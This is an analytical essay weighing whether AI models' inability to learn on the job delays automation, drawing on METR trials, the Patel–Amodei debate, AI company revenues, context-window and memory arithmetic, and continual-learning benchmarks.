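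A trial on open-source projects could understate how much context an AI lacks inside a company. In *Knowledge Activation*, Bakal (2026), an engineer at Yahoo, points out that models train on open-source code and so already know many of its conventions. A company's deployment rules, past decisions and the reasons for them are private.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. But the estimates probably understate the speedup, since the developers most enthusiastic about AI often refused to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks they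 didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much.

If the slowdown did turn into a speed-up, it came from better models and tools, without any new method of learning from each project. The new developers also came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. On Patel's view, AI should help more on those projects because a newcomer has less to catch up on, but the new developers' estimated gain was smaller. With intervals this wide, the difference could easily be chance, but it does not support his premise.

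Self-reports don't settle the matter. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But developers in the first trial had felt faster while AI was slowing them down. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

### Giving the AI the missing context

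A better experiment would keep the model fixed, vary how much it is told about one company, and measure the quality of its work. If Patel is right about context, the model's work should improve a lot as it gets more of it. If written context brought the model up to the level of an experienced employee, that would show it had lacked information rather than practice.

The evidence from 2026 falls short of this. Yahoo turned some of its internal knowledge into 87 packages of instructions that AI agents could use. Bakal surveyed 67 engineers there, who reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. That is useful but a small part of a working week, and the figure comes from users' own estimates of a system their company built.

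Bakal also cites two studies of files that tell a coding agent about the project it is working on. Liu and colleagues found that such files could cut the agent's running time by 28%. Gloaguen and colleagues found that they lowered the share of tasks completed and raised costs by over 20%, whether a person or a model had written them. These mixed results suggest that lack of information is not the whole problem, though the files may have left out what experienced developers know and never write down, or repeated what an agent could already find in the code. Neither study measured how much a model would gain from six months of real experience on the project.

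### When a learner overtakes a better starter

Whether learning matters more than initial ability also depends on how long a worker stays in the job. Suppose a new employee fails 50% of her tasks in week 1, and her failure rate then falls by a tenth each week, while a fixed model fails 25% throughout. Her failure rate drops below the model's in week 8, when it reaches 23.9% (50% × 0.9⁷). If she and the model each do the same number of tasks every week, she will have failed fewer in total from week 17. In this example, the model is the better choice for a two-month project, but the employee is better for a two-year job.

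Now suppose the developer replaces the model every six months with one that fails half as often. At her rate of learning, the employee halves her failures in less than seven weeks, so the model would never catch up if she kept going. Real people level off, so assume she stops improving when her failure rate reaches 5%, in week 23.

How much each new release reduces the failure rate depends on why the model fails. If every failure comes from a lack of general ability, each release can halve the whole rate. But if 10 of the original 25 percentage points come from the model not knowing things that only this employer could teach it, new releases can halve only the other 15.

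| Week | Employee | Model whose failures are all general | Model with 10 points of local failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 8 | 23.9% | 25% | 25% |
| 27 | 5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| 53 | 5% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| 79 | 5% | 3.1% | 11.9% |

In the general case, the fourth model overtakes her in week 79, so her ability to learn has delayed automation by about a year and a half. In the local case, the model's failure rate never falls below 10%, so new releases never replace her. The numbers are made up, but they show how two people can agree about the speed of AI progress and still disagree by decades about when a particular job will be automated, because they disagree about whether new releases can eliminate that last 10% of failures.

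Staff turnover strengthens the case for the model. If the employee leaves after a year, her replacement starts in week 53 with a 50% failure rate, compared with 6.3% for the general model. The replacement doesn't overtake the model until her 21st week, and she falls behind again six weeks later when the next version arrives. An employer might also choose the model earlier because it is cheap, or later because a few of its mistakes would be very expensive.

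### Where the premise fits best and worst

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple way to think about what learning would be worth. Treat a project as E decisions, and let ν be the share for which the AI can't guess what its user wants. The user has to explain those, and must also check the work, correct it and divide it into manageable pieces. If each of these costs a constant amount per decision, the user's total effort is

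H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three c's are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing. Doubling the project doubles the effort, however good the AI is. With ν at 0.3, a project of 1,000 decisions needs 300 explanations. But if the AI learned as it went, so that the chance of needing an explanation at decision t was 1/t, it would need only about seven. Liang calls this kind of learning the likeliest way for his conclusion to fail.

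The model is based on assumptions, not workplace data, and even the AI that needs seven explanations still leaves its user with 1,000 decisions to check. It suggests that learning on the job is most valuable when an employer's wishes are hard to guess and come up often. An AI has few examples to learn from if those wishes rarely recur, and it already knows most of them if they are standard across the industry.

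The premise therefore fits best where a few people hold knowledge that nobody has written down, use it in most of their work and stay for years. Good examples are the video editor, the maintainer of an old and unusual codebase, and an account manager who knows which of a client's complaints are serious. The premise fits worst where thousands of people do similar work and leave good records, or where automatic tests can check the result. Much customer support is like this, and so are routine software repairs, though the maintainers' head start shows that even small repairs can depend on local knowledge.

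If a company is willing to give a task to a skilled freelancer for a week, the task doesn't require years of experience at that company, and a model that never learns on the job could do it once its general ability is good enough. Patel's premise is most plausible for work that companies hesitate to give to a temp.

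## Does slow adoption show that something is missing from the models?

If much of office work depends on knowing one employer's business, companies should be slow to hand it over to AI, however well the models do on tests. Patel complained in December 2025 that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. He concluded that the models lack something. The rival explanation is diffusion lag, the delay between when a technology can do something and when it is widely used. A forecaster who blames diffusion lag can keep an early date for when AI will be able to automate office work and expect the economic effects later.

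### New employees and new machines

Patel calls diffusion lag "cope", a comforting excuse for slow adoption. He points out that companies hire people all the time, even though good applicants are hard to identify and hiring mistakes are expensive. He argues that an AI with a good worker's abilities would be much easier to take on. It could read all the company's messages and files in minutes and share what other copies had learned, and the company could start another copy of a model it already trusted. Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who says that skilled and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately and that AGI will be able to do so in the same ways.

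Byrnes's post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) is about a future AGI that could found companies and learn new skills by itself. It says that today's language models would fail badly at running a company. Byrnes thinks economists wrongly expect AGI to spread like a machine, when it would behave more like a worker. Patel applies the same comparison to today's AI and argues that, because it is not spreading the way workers do, it can't yet be much like a worker.

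The essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* uses historical examples to argue for patience. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and two hundred years later farmers were still ploughing with horses. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, because replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor achieved little. Owners had to give each machine its own motor and then rearrange the building to suit the flow of work.

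But most of the delays the essay describes for steam came from the engines themselves. Newcomen's engine could only push back and forth. It also used so much fuel that it was economical only where energy was cheap, as at coal mines, and it was far too heavy to power a vehicle. It would have been wrong in 1750 to blame mill owners for being slow to adopt it. The history therefore gives Patel some support too, and only the electric motor is a clear case of a good technology that spread slowly because its users had to reorganise.

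In a comment on the essay, Gwern.net's writer describes looking for artists to draw decorative initial letters, which might have cost thousands of dollars and taken months. The writer gave up the search the same night that image generators became good enough. Adoption can be that quick when AI can do the whole task and the buyer doesn't need anyone's permission.

The comparison with hiring has weaknesses. Another commenter doubted that the typical immigrant integrates within months, since running an important desk at a bank is very different from picking up odd jobs. Companies also have contracts, managers and employment law for dealing with people. A bank knows who is responsible when an employee approves a bad loan, but may have to work that out for an AI. *The next paradigm* also notes that employers often describe new employees as not net productive for six months or more. Employers accept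 this because they expect the person to improve, but they have no such reason to wait for a model that will be no better in month seven. So Patel overstates how quickly people fit in, but their slow start makes learning on the job look more important.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended diffusion lag as an explanation for slow adoption in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast. His example was Claude Code, which is easy for any developer to set up, yet a large food company adopts it many months after individual developers and start-ups do. The company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it, its leaders have to persuade managers two levels down, and someone has to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. Old software may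 also need rewriting to fit, and although the model can do that, someone has to tell it to first.

Amodei sells the product, so he has an interest in blaming the customers' procedures. But uncertainty about adoption costs him money, because Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two in advance. He said that if it bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. His hunch was that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one or two years away, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after that, or five at most. A forecaster who agrees with him should add this delay to the date of the economic effects without changing the date when AI reaches that ability.

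The two men disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. Patel accepted that diffusion could cause a slight slowdown. Amodei said that current models are not AGI, and that everyone in Washington would know if they were. So both think the models still lack something. They differ over whether on-the-job learning is an essential part of what is missing, since Amodei thinks AI could earn trillions without it.

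Slow adoption could also delay the ability itself. "AI as Normal Technology", a paper discussed in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, argues that each round of AI progress must wait until companies have widely deployed the previous one. That would matter most for skills that AI can acquire only in real workplaces, and less for coding, which developers can improve in the laboratory.

### What each explanation predicts

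Neither Patel nor Amodei proposed a test, but their explanations suggest different answers to three questions.

| Question | If the models lack an ability | If companies are slow to adopt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who adopts first? | Those whose tasks need little local knowledge, whatever the size of the company | Individuals and start-ups, with large companies later adopting AI for the same tasks |
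| Does use deepen without a better model? | It soon levels off | It keeps growing as companies change their procedures |
| What happens when a better model comes out? | Use rises at once, even in companies that change nothing | Use rises slowly until companies reorganise |

The adoption of Claude Code seems to fit the second explanation, since start-ups and large companies can buy the same tool for similar work. But a large company's software may also be older and full of decisions that nobody wrote down, in which case the company would gain less from a model that cannot learn them. A jump in use after a new release is ambiguous too, because a better model can also shorten the diffusion lag. Amodei said that some large companies were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process for Claude Code because it was so productive.

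### How much the AI companies earn

Anthropic's figures come from its own disclosures before a stock-market listing. Its revenue was $16.96 billion between July and September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later.

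The figures for OpenAI are less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed person for the company's $10 billion of revenue in the same quarter. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also cites unnamed sources, who said OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion in late September. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts it at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The lower figure fits better with quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

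The latest run rates add up to about $131 billion. This sum is rough because the dates differ by a month and the companies count revenue differently. The Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The sum also leaves out Google and every other AI developer.

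Anthropic's revenue run rate grew by $10 billion in a month, while OpenAI's did not grow in two months. The lack of on-the-job learning can't explain this difference, because both companies sell models whose weights normally stay fixed in use. Prices, products and competition must account for much of the difference, and they also affect total revenue.

### The revenue test

Patel argued that if models were at AGI level, customers would willingly spend trillions of dollars a year on them, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions in wages. He wrote that AI companies' revenue was about 10,000 times lower because the models were nowhere near as capable as those workers.

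That factor was too large even when he wrote it. Anthropic had a run rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and a little over a third of that in the same quarter of 2025, which is a rate of at least $13 billion a year. Together, the two companies were therefore earning at least $23 billion a year. The wage total is much less certain. In the interview with Amodei, Patel said people in general earn more than $50 trillion, so the table uses $50 trillion as a high figure for knowledge workers and $10 trillion as a low one.

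| Knowledge workers' yearly pay | Pay ÷ revenue, late 2025 ($23 billion) | Pay ÷ revenue, late 2026 ($131 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 trillion | 435 | 76 |
| $20 trillion | 870 | 153 |
| $50 trillion | 2,174 | 382 |

The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude than four, and about a year later it was between 2 and 2.5. It narrowed slightly less than the table shows, because OpenAI was still growing at the end of 2025.

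It would be a mistake to read the new ratio as the share of office work that AI now does. Suppose all the revenue came from work that people would otherwise have been paid to do. Then

revenue ÷ wages = s × p,

where s is the share of the work, by wages, that AI does and p is the price of AI as a fraction of the wage it replaces. With wages of $20 trillion, the left side is about 0.66%. If AI costs a tenth as much as a person, it does 6.6% of the work. If it costs a hundredth as much, it does 66%. The second answer is obviously wrong, but nothing in the revenue figures rules it out.

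Competition also pushes p down. The Straits Times describes OpenAI's recent price cuts as aggressive. If several companies sold equally good AI workers cheaply, their combined revenue could stay far below what human workers had earned, even if AI replaced all of them. Byrnes argues in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* that a cheap technology can change the world a great deal without adding much to measured GDP, and his warning also applies to Patel's test. But revenue can also overstate how much labour AI has replaced, because it includes money from homework help, advertising and programs that nobody would have paid a person to write.

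Revenue growth is still relevant to Patel's forecast that AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after progress on learning. Two companies had already passed $100 billion by late 2026. If they reach $300 billion with models that still learn little from each job, it will be hard to argue that the lack of learning was keeping revenue below that level, although it could still be keeping revenue from reaching trillions.

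Amodei's expectations have held up fairly well. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and he guessed that the growth would slow somewhat. Tenfold growth would have taken its run rate from $10 billion to $100 billion during 2026. The run rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October, but quarterly growth had slowed from over 140% to about 47%, which compounds to less than fivefold a year.

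### Wide use and deep use

Anthropic's filing gives some evidence on whether customers do more with AI after adopting it. According to Financial Express, the company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Its revenue over the previous 12 months had risen about 13-fold. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that about two-thirds of its revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900.

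That is hard to explain if companies simply try AI, find out what it can't do and stop there. But Anthropic also released better models during the year. Customers may have been reorganising their work around AI, as Amodei's explanation predicts, or the new models may have been able to do tasks that the old ones couldn't. Spending can also rise faster than useful work, because Anthropic's agent products need more computing, according to NDTV Profit.

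Individual users provide a different kind of evidence because they face fewer obstacles. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh contrasted electricity, which boosted productivity only after factories had been reconfigured, with AI, which goes directly to individuals. A freelance writer can start using ChatGPT immediately, without a legal department's approval. Yet only about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A subscription would be a bargain for freelancers if ChatGPT could do most of their work.

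This gives Patel some support, though many of the other 91.5% may use ChatGPT for recipes or schoolwork, or find the free version good enough. It also shows the limits of counting users. A survey that asks companies whether they use AI, like the US Census Bureau's, can count a company where one person drafts emails with AI the same as one that has rebuilt a department around it.

### Lots of code, a smaller speed-up

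The gap between AI's output and its effect is clearest in software. In the February interview, Amodei said that AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic and some of its customers, but he called this a very weak measure. He estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of only 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Patel asked where the renaissance of new software was if the tools were so productive.

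Part of the answer is Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned. Speeding up one step of a process can save at most that step's share of the total time. Suppose writing code takes 20% of a project, and AI removes nine-tenths of that time. The project still needs 82% of its original time, so the team works about 1.22 times as fast. Nearly all of the remaining time goes to deciding what to build, testing it and getting other people to agree. Some of those steps may need on-the-job learning, but others are slow for different reasons.

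Anthropic should have less delay in adopting AI than almost any other company, because it develops Claude and employs people who want to use it. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, yet Financial Express reports that the company's workforce had grown by about 170% in a year, to roughly 5,300. If slow purchasing and cautious managers were all that kept AI from replacing office workers, Anthropic would hardly have needed to hire so many more.

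This is better evidence of a missing ability than the revenue totals. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its staff, and a company growing that quickly may hire even when each employee gets far more done. It also doesn't show which ability is missing. Amodei said that customers rarely complain that Claude Code is unfamiliar with their code or hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that the codebase gives programmers a written memory of the work, and said he didn't know how many other jobs have one.

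### Four companies that look the same from outside

Several other weaknesses could explain why models that do well on tests bring in so little money. Amodei thought that models were not yet reliable enough at operating a computer. Patel himself gives a reason unrelated to learning: the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so comparing a model with the median worker overstates the model's value.

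A made-up example shows why national totals can't separate these causes. An employee does a task for $50. If AI does it instead, the employee spends $15 worth of time checking the result and, if the AI has failed, another $50 worth redoing the task. The expected cost of using AI is therefore the price of running it, plus $15, plus $50 times its failure rate.

| Company | Obstacle | AI success rate | Running cost | Expected cost per task |
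| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The model doesn't know the company's unwritten rules | 40% | $5 | $50 |
| B | The model makes careless mistakes | 40% | $5 | $50 |
| C | The model is expensive to run | 80% | $25 | $50 |
| D | The security team hasn't approved it | 80% | $5 | $30 |

Companies A, B and C would save nothing by using AI. Company D would save $20 a task but isn't allowed to use it. None of the four buys AI, so they add nothing to AI revenue and count as non-users in a survey. Only company A supports the argument about on-the-job learning.

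Someone inside the companies could tell them apart. At A, the model would break the same rules every week until an experienced employee explained them. At B, it would get a task right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, and explanations would help much less. C would start buying when the price fell, and D when its security team approved, even if the model stayed the same.

A large company could directly test the value of learning by giving many teams that do similar work the same model, with the same permissions, for six months. Half of the teams would use a system that kept every correction and note, and the other half would use one that was reset each week. If the first group's lead kept growing, the company could put a value on what the system had learned. Comparing the system with new employees who started on the same day would show how much more a person learns in that time. The company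 should count finished work that customers accept, since more lines of code or drafted emails may not benefit anyone.

To measure diffusion lag as well, the company could give some teams a newer model, some redesigned procedures, some both, and some neither. A large gain from the new model alone would suggest a missing ability, while a large gain from new procedures alone would suggest slow adoption. But the company would have to keep some teams on an outdated model for half a year, which a manager who thinks the new one is better will not want to do.

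## Can long contexts and written notes take the place of learning?

An AI system can keep all the corrections it receives without changing its weights, either by holding them in its context window or by saving them in files that it rereads before each task. If that works nearly as well as human learning, the gap Patel describes may not delay automation much, since developers would only have to improve features their products already have.

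Amodei thinks in-context learning might be enough. He told Patel that broad training already gives a model wider knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning can add what is specific to a job. He said it resembles the way people learn at work, but is "a little weaker and a little short term". He first saw broad training produce this ability in the days of GPT-2. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model continued the pattern, in effect doing a crude statistical regression that it had never seen done on those numbers.

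Amodei's main example is coding. A new engineer may need six months to understand a large codebase, whereas a model can read the code into its context window and start work. When Patel objected that few jobs leave such a complete written record, Amodei answered that Patel had conceded the main point, which is that where there is a record, reading it can replace months of learning.

Reading the code can give a model some of what a maintainer knows, but not all of it. In a small test by METR, models from 2024 did much worse than the maintainers on METR's own codebase. Newer models can take in far more of a codebase at once, so the gap may have shrunk.

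Companies can also create a record where none exists. Asked about Patel's video editor, Amodei said an AI would watch the earlier interviews, read the audience's comments, question the staff and study the history of edits. The edits may be the most useful, because they show what an editor cut and kept even if she never explained why. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of the computer skills this would require, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. Patel was not convinced. He now rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips, but he still hired people to do it.

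Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is more confident than Amodei. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), published in his newsletter, Interconnects, he argued that AI systems will certainly learn continually, but not in the way people do. He compared AI companies to aircraft makers who have stopped trying to build a bird and want to get from the Wright brothers' machine to the 737 as quickly as possible. If the companies keep scaling, he expects the result to be indistinguishable from human learning. A reader objected in the comments that models cannot take in new information continuously. The reply was that more context, computing and tools would produce the same behaviour without changing the weights.

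Lambert offered little evidence. He said that ChatGPT's memory feature had become far better for him, and he expected models released by early 2027 to make such features seem magical. Several readers doubted this. One compared a chatbot with memory to an amnesiac relying on a very long diary. Another said that after a month of daily conversation, a model recalls some of what you told it but performs no better than it did at the start.

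Mowshowitz made the more practical argument that Patel gave up on notes too early. Patel could save a set of his rewrites and load them at the start of each session so that the model doesn't forget his style. Someone who wants to stop Claude Code from undoing an optimisation could explain the reason for it in a code comment, which the model would see before changing anything. Mowshowitz didn't know whether the comment would work yet, but thought it should.

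He also thought the saxophone analogy leaves out tools. He was confident that, given enough attempts, he could write a program that made a robot play the instrument almost perfectly. A model likewise doesn't have to acquire every skill itself if it can write software that does the job. Even if it never learns to notice when a pause lasts too long, for example, it can write a program that measures the pauses in every interview the host has approved.

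Mowshowitz's argument about investment matters more for forecasts. Employers will train a person for years before her work covers what they spend on her, but few put that much effort into preparing an AI system, because a better model will come out in a few months. If general progress slowed, that preparation would become more worthwhile, and companies would have a reason to close part of the learning gap with better records and tools. This makes a very long delay somewhat less likely.

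### Half a year in a context window

Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. Someone who spent all of it reading at 250 words a minute would read 15 million words (1,000 × 60 × 250), or about 20 million tokens at four tokens for every three words. A context window of 1 million tokens holds a twentieth of that, which is 50 hours of reading, or a little more than a working week.

No one would spend all 1,000 hours reading, and most of what the video editor read would be useless later. If the host gave her 20 corrections a day, each 100 words long, six months of corrections would come to about 330,000 tokens, which would fit in today's context window. The footage they refer to would not fit, and a note that a cut came too late is hard to interpret without seeing the cut.

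Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers in *The huge potential implications of long context inference* what would follow if models could use 10 billion tokens of context, 500 times as many as in those 1,000 hours of reading. It regards such long contexts as one approach to continual learning, by which it means learning new knowledge after deployment.

The first difficulty is memory, because the model's detailed record of its context, known as the key-value cache, grows with every token. The model processes each token through a stack of layers, and in every layer it stores a key, which it compares with later tokens, and a value, the information they take from it if the match is good. Each layer has several sets of keys and values, called heads, so the storage for one token is

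2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At 2 bytes per number, its key-value cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 megabytes. Twenty million tokens would need about 6.5 terabytes for a single user. The model's weights take up only 0.14 terabytes, and all users can share them. The cache becomes larger than the weights at about 430,000 tokens.

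Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) concludes from this growth that systems that learn continuously will have to move information from the text into the weights. Baseten sells services for running AI models, so it has some commercial interest in which approach wins. The growth also depends on the model's design, and designers have found several ways to reduce it.

The formula already includes the saving from sharing keys and values between heads. A model like this can have 64 heads that look things up but only eight sets of keys and values. Without sharing, the cache would be eight times as large. Storing each number in one byte instead of two halves the total to about 3.3 terabytes. If 60 of the 80 layers also kept only the last few thousand tokens, it would fall to about 0.8 terabytes. Other designs compress the keys and values before storing them, or have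 the model consult only a small selection of earlier tokens, which saves time even when it doesn't save space. Each saving risks losing information the model will need, but together they make it plausible that long context is an engineering problem, as Amodei claims.

The second difficulty is that a model may not make good use of what is in its context window. Patel said people notice models getting worse when the context becomes very long. Amodei said this may happen because developers train a model on shorter texts than the model later has to handle, and he saw no obstacle to training on longer ones. Patel wondered whether developers could then train on fewer texts with the same amount of computing, but they didn't pursue the question.

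*NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested this by hiding one fact in a long text and asking a question that shared no important words with the fact. The text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o is several generations old, and its successors handle long texts better. But the test is more like office work than a phrase search is, because situations where an employer's old instruction matters rarely repeat its wording.

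### How an agent loses track of its own history

Since the full history of a long job won't fit, an agent has to shorten it. Products differ in the details, but the cycle usually goes something like this:

1. The agent works, and its harness adds every instruction, file, command and result to the context window. The record is complete, although the model may overlook parts of it.
2. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary, and the harness continues from the summary without the full record. The model has to decide which details to keep before anyone knows which will matter.
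3. The agent saves some conclusions as notes in files or a database. If a conclusion is wrong, the mistake now lasts beyond the session.
4. At the start of a later task, the harness searches the notes and puts the closest matches into the context window. The search can miss a relevant note because it uses different words.
5. The model reads those notes without any memory of having written them, and has to work out whether they still apply.

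Patel's lost optimisation is an example of the second step going wrong. A consultant on Interconnects, who runs more than ten projects with Claude Code, described an error of the third kind. An email mentions a project worth 100,000, and the agent records that the consultant has 100,000. He therefore keeps his original material, including voice recordings of up to an hour, because even a moment where he corrects himself contains information the model can use.

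The originals are worth keeping, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose an agent summarises its history once a week and each summary preserves 95% of the useful details. After 26 weeks, only 26% of the details from the first week are left (0.95²⁶). If a search finds 90% of those, and the model applies 90% of the details found, the agent uses about 21% of the first week's details. An agent that kept the originals and searched them directly would use 81%. Both agents have the same model weights, so an engineer could produce most of this improvement without any advance in learning.

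Developers could also train models to take better notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, sketches an untested way to do this with reinforcement learning. The difficulty would be deciding which notes to reward. A note about a client's habits may turn out to be useful only when the client complains eight months later, which is too late to reward it during training.

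Other knowledge, such as the editor's sense that a clip feels slow, never gets into the notes because nobody can put it into words. Examples can convey some of it, as Patel's rewritten paragraphs did. A million-token window has room for 300 passages of 1,000 words, each before and after editing, which come to about 800,000 tokens. Video takes about a million tokens an hour, so 120 half-minute clips would fill the same window. The objection that some skill can't be written down therefore applies less to a copy editor than to a film editor, and it applies less to both as windows grow.

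### Can a model learn a whole new subject from its context?

Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), makes an argument that would apply even if the context window were unlimited. Language models get much of their ability by imitating text. Byrnes imagines a model that learns by watching another system play the Atari game Breakout. That system starts out playing at random and improves over a million steps by changing its own weights. The imitator's weights are frozen after training. To keep improving as the original would, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes using only the temporary numbers it computes while reading. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in practice. The same would be true of a model trained on the writings of people, whose brains were changing as they wrote.

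In Byrnes's second thought experiment, which is closer to ordinary work, a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that it could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. The concepts in linear algebra depend on one another, so a reader who doesn't yet understand matrices can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors. A student would spend weeks with the textbooks, using what she had already learned to understand what came next. But the model's weights don't change as it reads, and for each new token it has only one pass through its layers to make sense of everything in the books.

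A commenter replied that the model can write notes to itself as it reasons. It could write an explanation of what a matrix is, and the cache for that explanation would then do what updated weights do in a person. Byrnes answered that what the model works out in a late layer cannot pass directly to an early layer when it processes the next token, so the early layers always start from scratch. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that the model can pass the information on indirectly by writing it in words and then reading them from the first layer up. Byrnes regards those words as just another page of a textbook that the model does not understand.

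By the end, their disagreement had narrowed to whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass. The commenter thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one failed. He admitted that current models are bad at this and that the training would be inefficient. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the disagreement remains open.

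Another commenter agreed with Byrnes about the limit but thought that imitation was not the cause. If each step of learning takes at least one layer, a model with 80 layers can fit at most about 80 steps into one pass, whatever its training method. A network that fed the results of its last layer back into its first would not have that limit, and training by imitation might teach it to keep learning.

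A possible counterexample comes from *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, which describes an agent that trained on the record of another system's learning and then learned new control tasks with frozen weights. Byrnes objected that the published curves don't show the agent beating the best performance it had seen. If you watch a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss and then beat it yourself in five minutes, you have learned how to beat that boss, which is different from learning how to learn. The commenter who raised the example conceded that he had misread one graph, but thought another result might still be a counterexample.

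Even if Byrnes is right, much office work would fall outside his argument, because a model already has every concept it needs to follow a note about long introductions. The argument is stronger where the new ideas depend on one another, as in an unusual private codebase, which Byrnes gives as a case where models tend to fail, and strongest in research that needs new concepts. The commenter who defended notes doubted that automating AI research would need many new concepts, since the field's main ideas are already in the training data. A forecaster could therefore accept Byrnes's view of linear algebra and still expect models with frozen weights to do a large share of office work.

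### Tests of agents that ought to improve

A good test of notes compares the same model on the same work with and without its earlier experience. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and sales prediction. They designed each series of tasks around a hidden regularity that a model could not know from training. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

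They measured learning with a normalised gain:

gain = (average score with experience − average score without it) ÷ (maximum score − average score without it).

If a system scores 40 out of 100 when it starts each task afresh and 55 when it keeps its history, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Measuring the gain as a share of the possible improvement allows comparison between strong and weak models. In practice, no system can gain 100%, because even a perfect learner needs a few tasks to discover the rules.

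The simplest method, keeping the full history in the context window, produced the best result, a gain of 25.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the same model instead kept a notepad that it updated at every turn, it gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons and revises it after each task, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system, at $62.80 for a full run. Sonnet's overall performance was also worse with the notepad than with the full history. On a scale where zero is the performance of GPT-5.4 with no experience, Sonnet scored 3.5% with the notepad and 22.3% with the full history.

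These results support Amodei's view more than the claims of people who sell memory systems. Models do learn from what is in the context window, and they learn less when that material is shortened first. But the comparison favors the full history, which the system truncated only if it outgrew the window. The history of a six-month job would outgrow the window many times over, so the agent would need the notes, which did worse here.

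Asawa and colleagues also found mistakes that more space wouldn't fix. Agents formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Even with the full history, they relied too much on the latest tasks and too little on relevant older ones. A new employee can make both mistakes, and the benchmark's main comparison has no human scores, so it doesn't show how much better a person would do. The models tested were a generation behind by autumn 2026.

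*Continual Learning Exam* uses more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task has five assignments, and the later ones build on the earlier ones. An agent must pass one assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its notes throughout. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

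Those scores can't separate learning from general ability without a second run in which the agent's notes are wiped, even though they look like a failure to learn. A model that learned nothing could produce them. Suppose it had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached, regardless of earlier results. It would pass about 46% of all assignments, because each failure also prevents it from reaching the ones that follow, and it would finish all five in about 24% of tasks (0.75⁵). A system that learned a lot but found the later assignments much harder might score the same.

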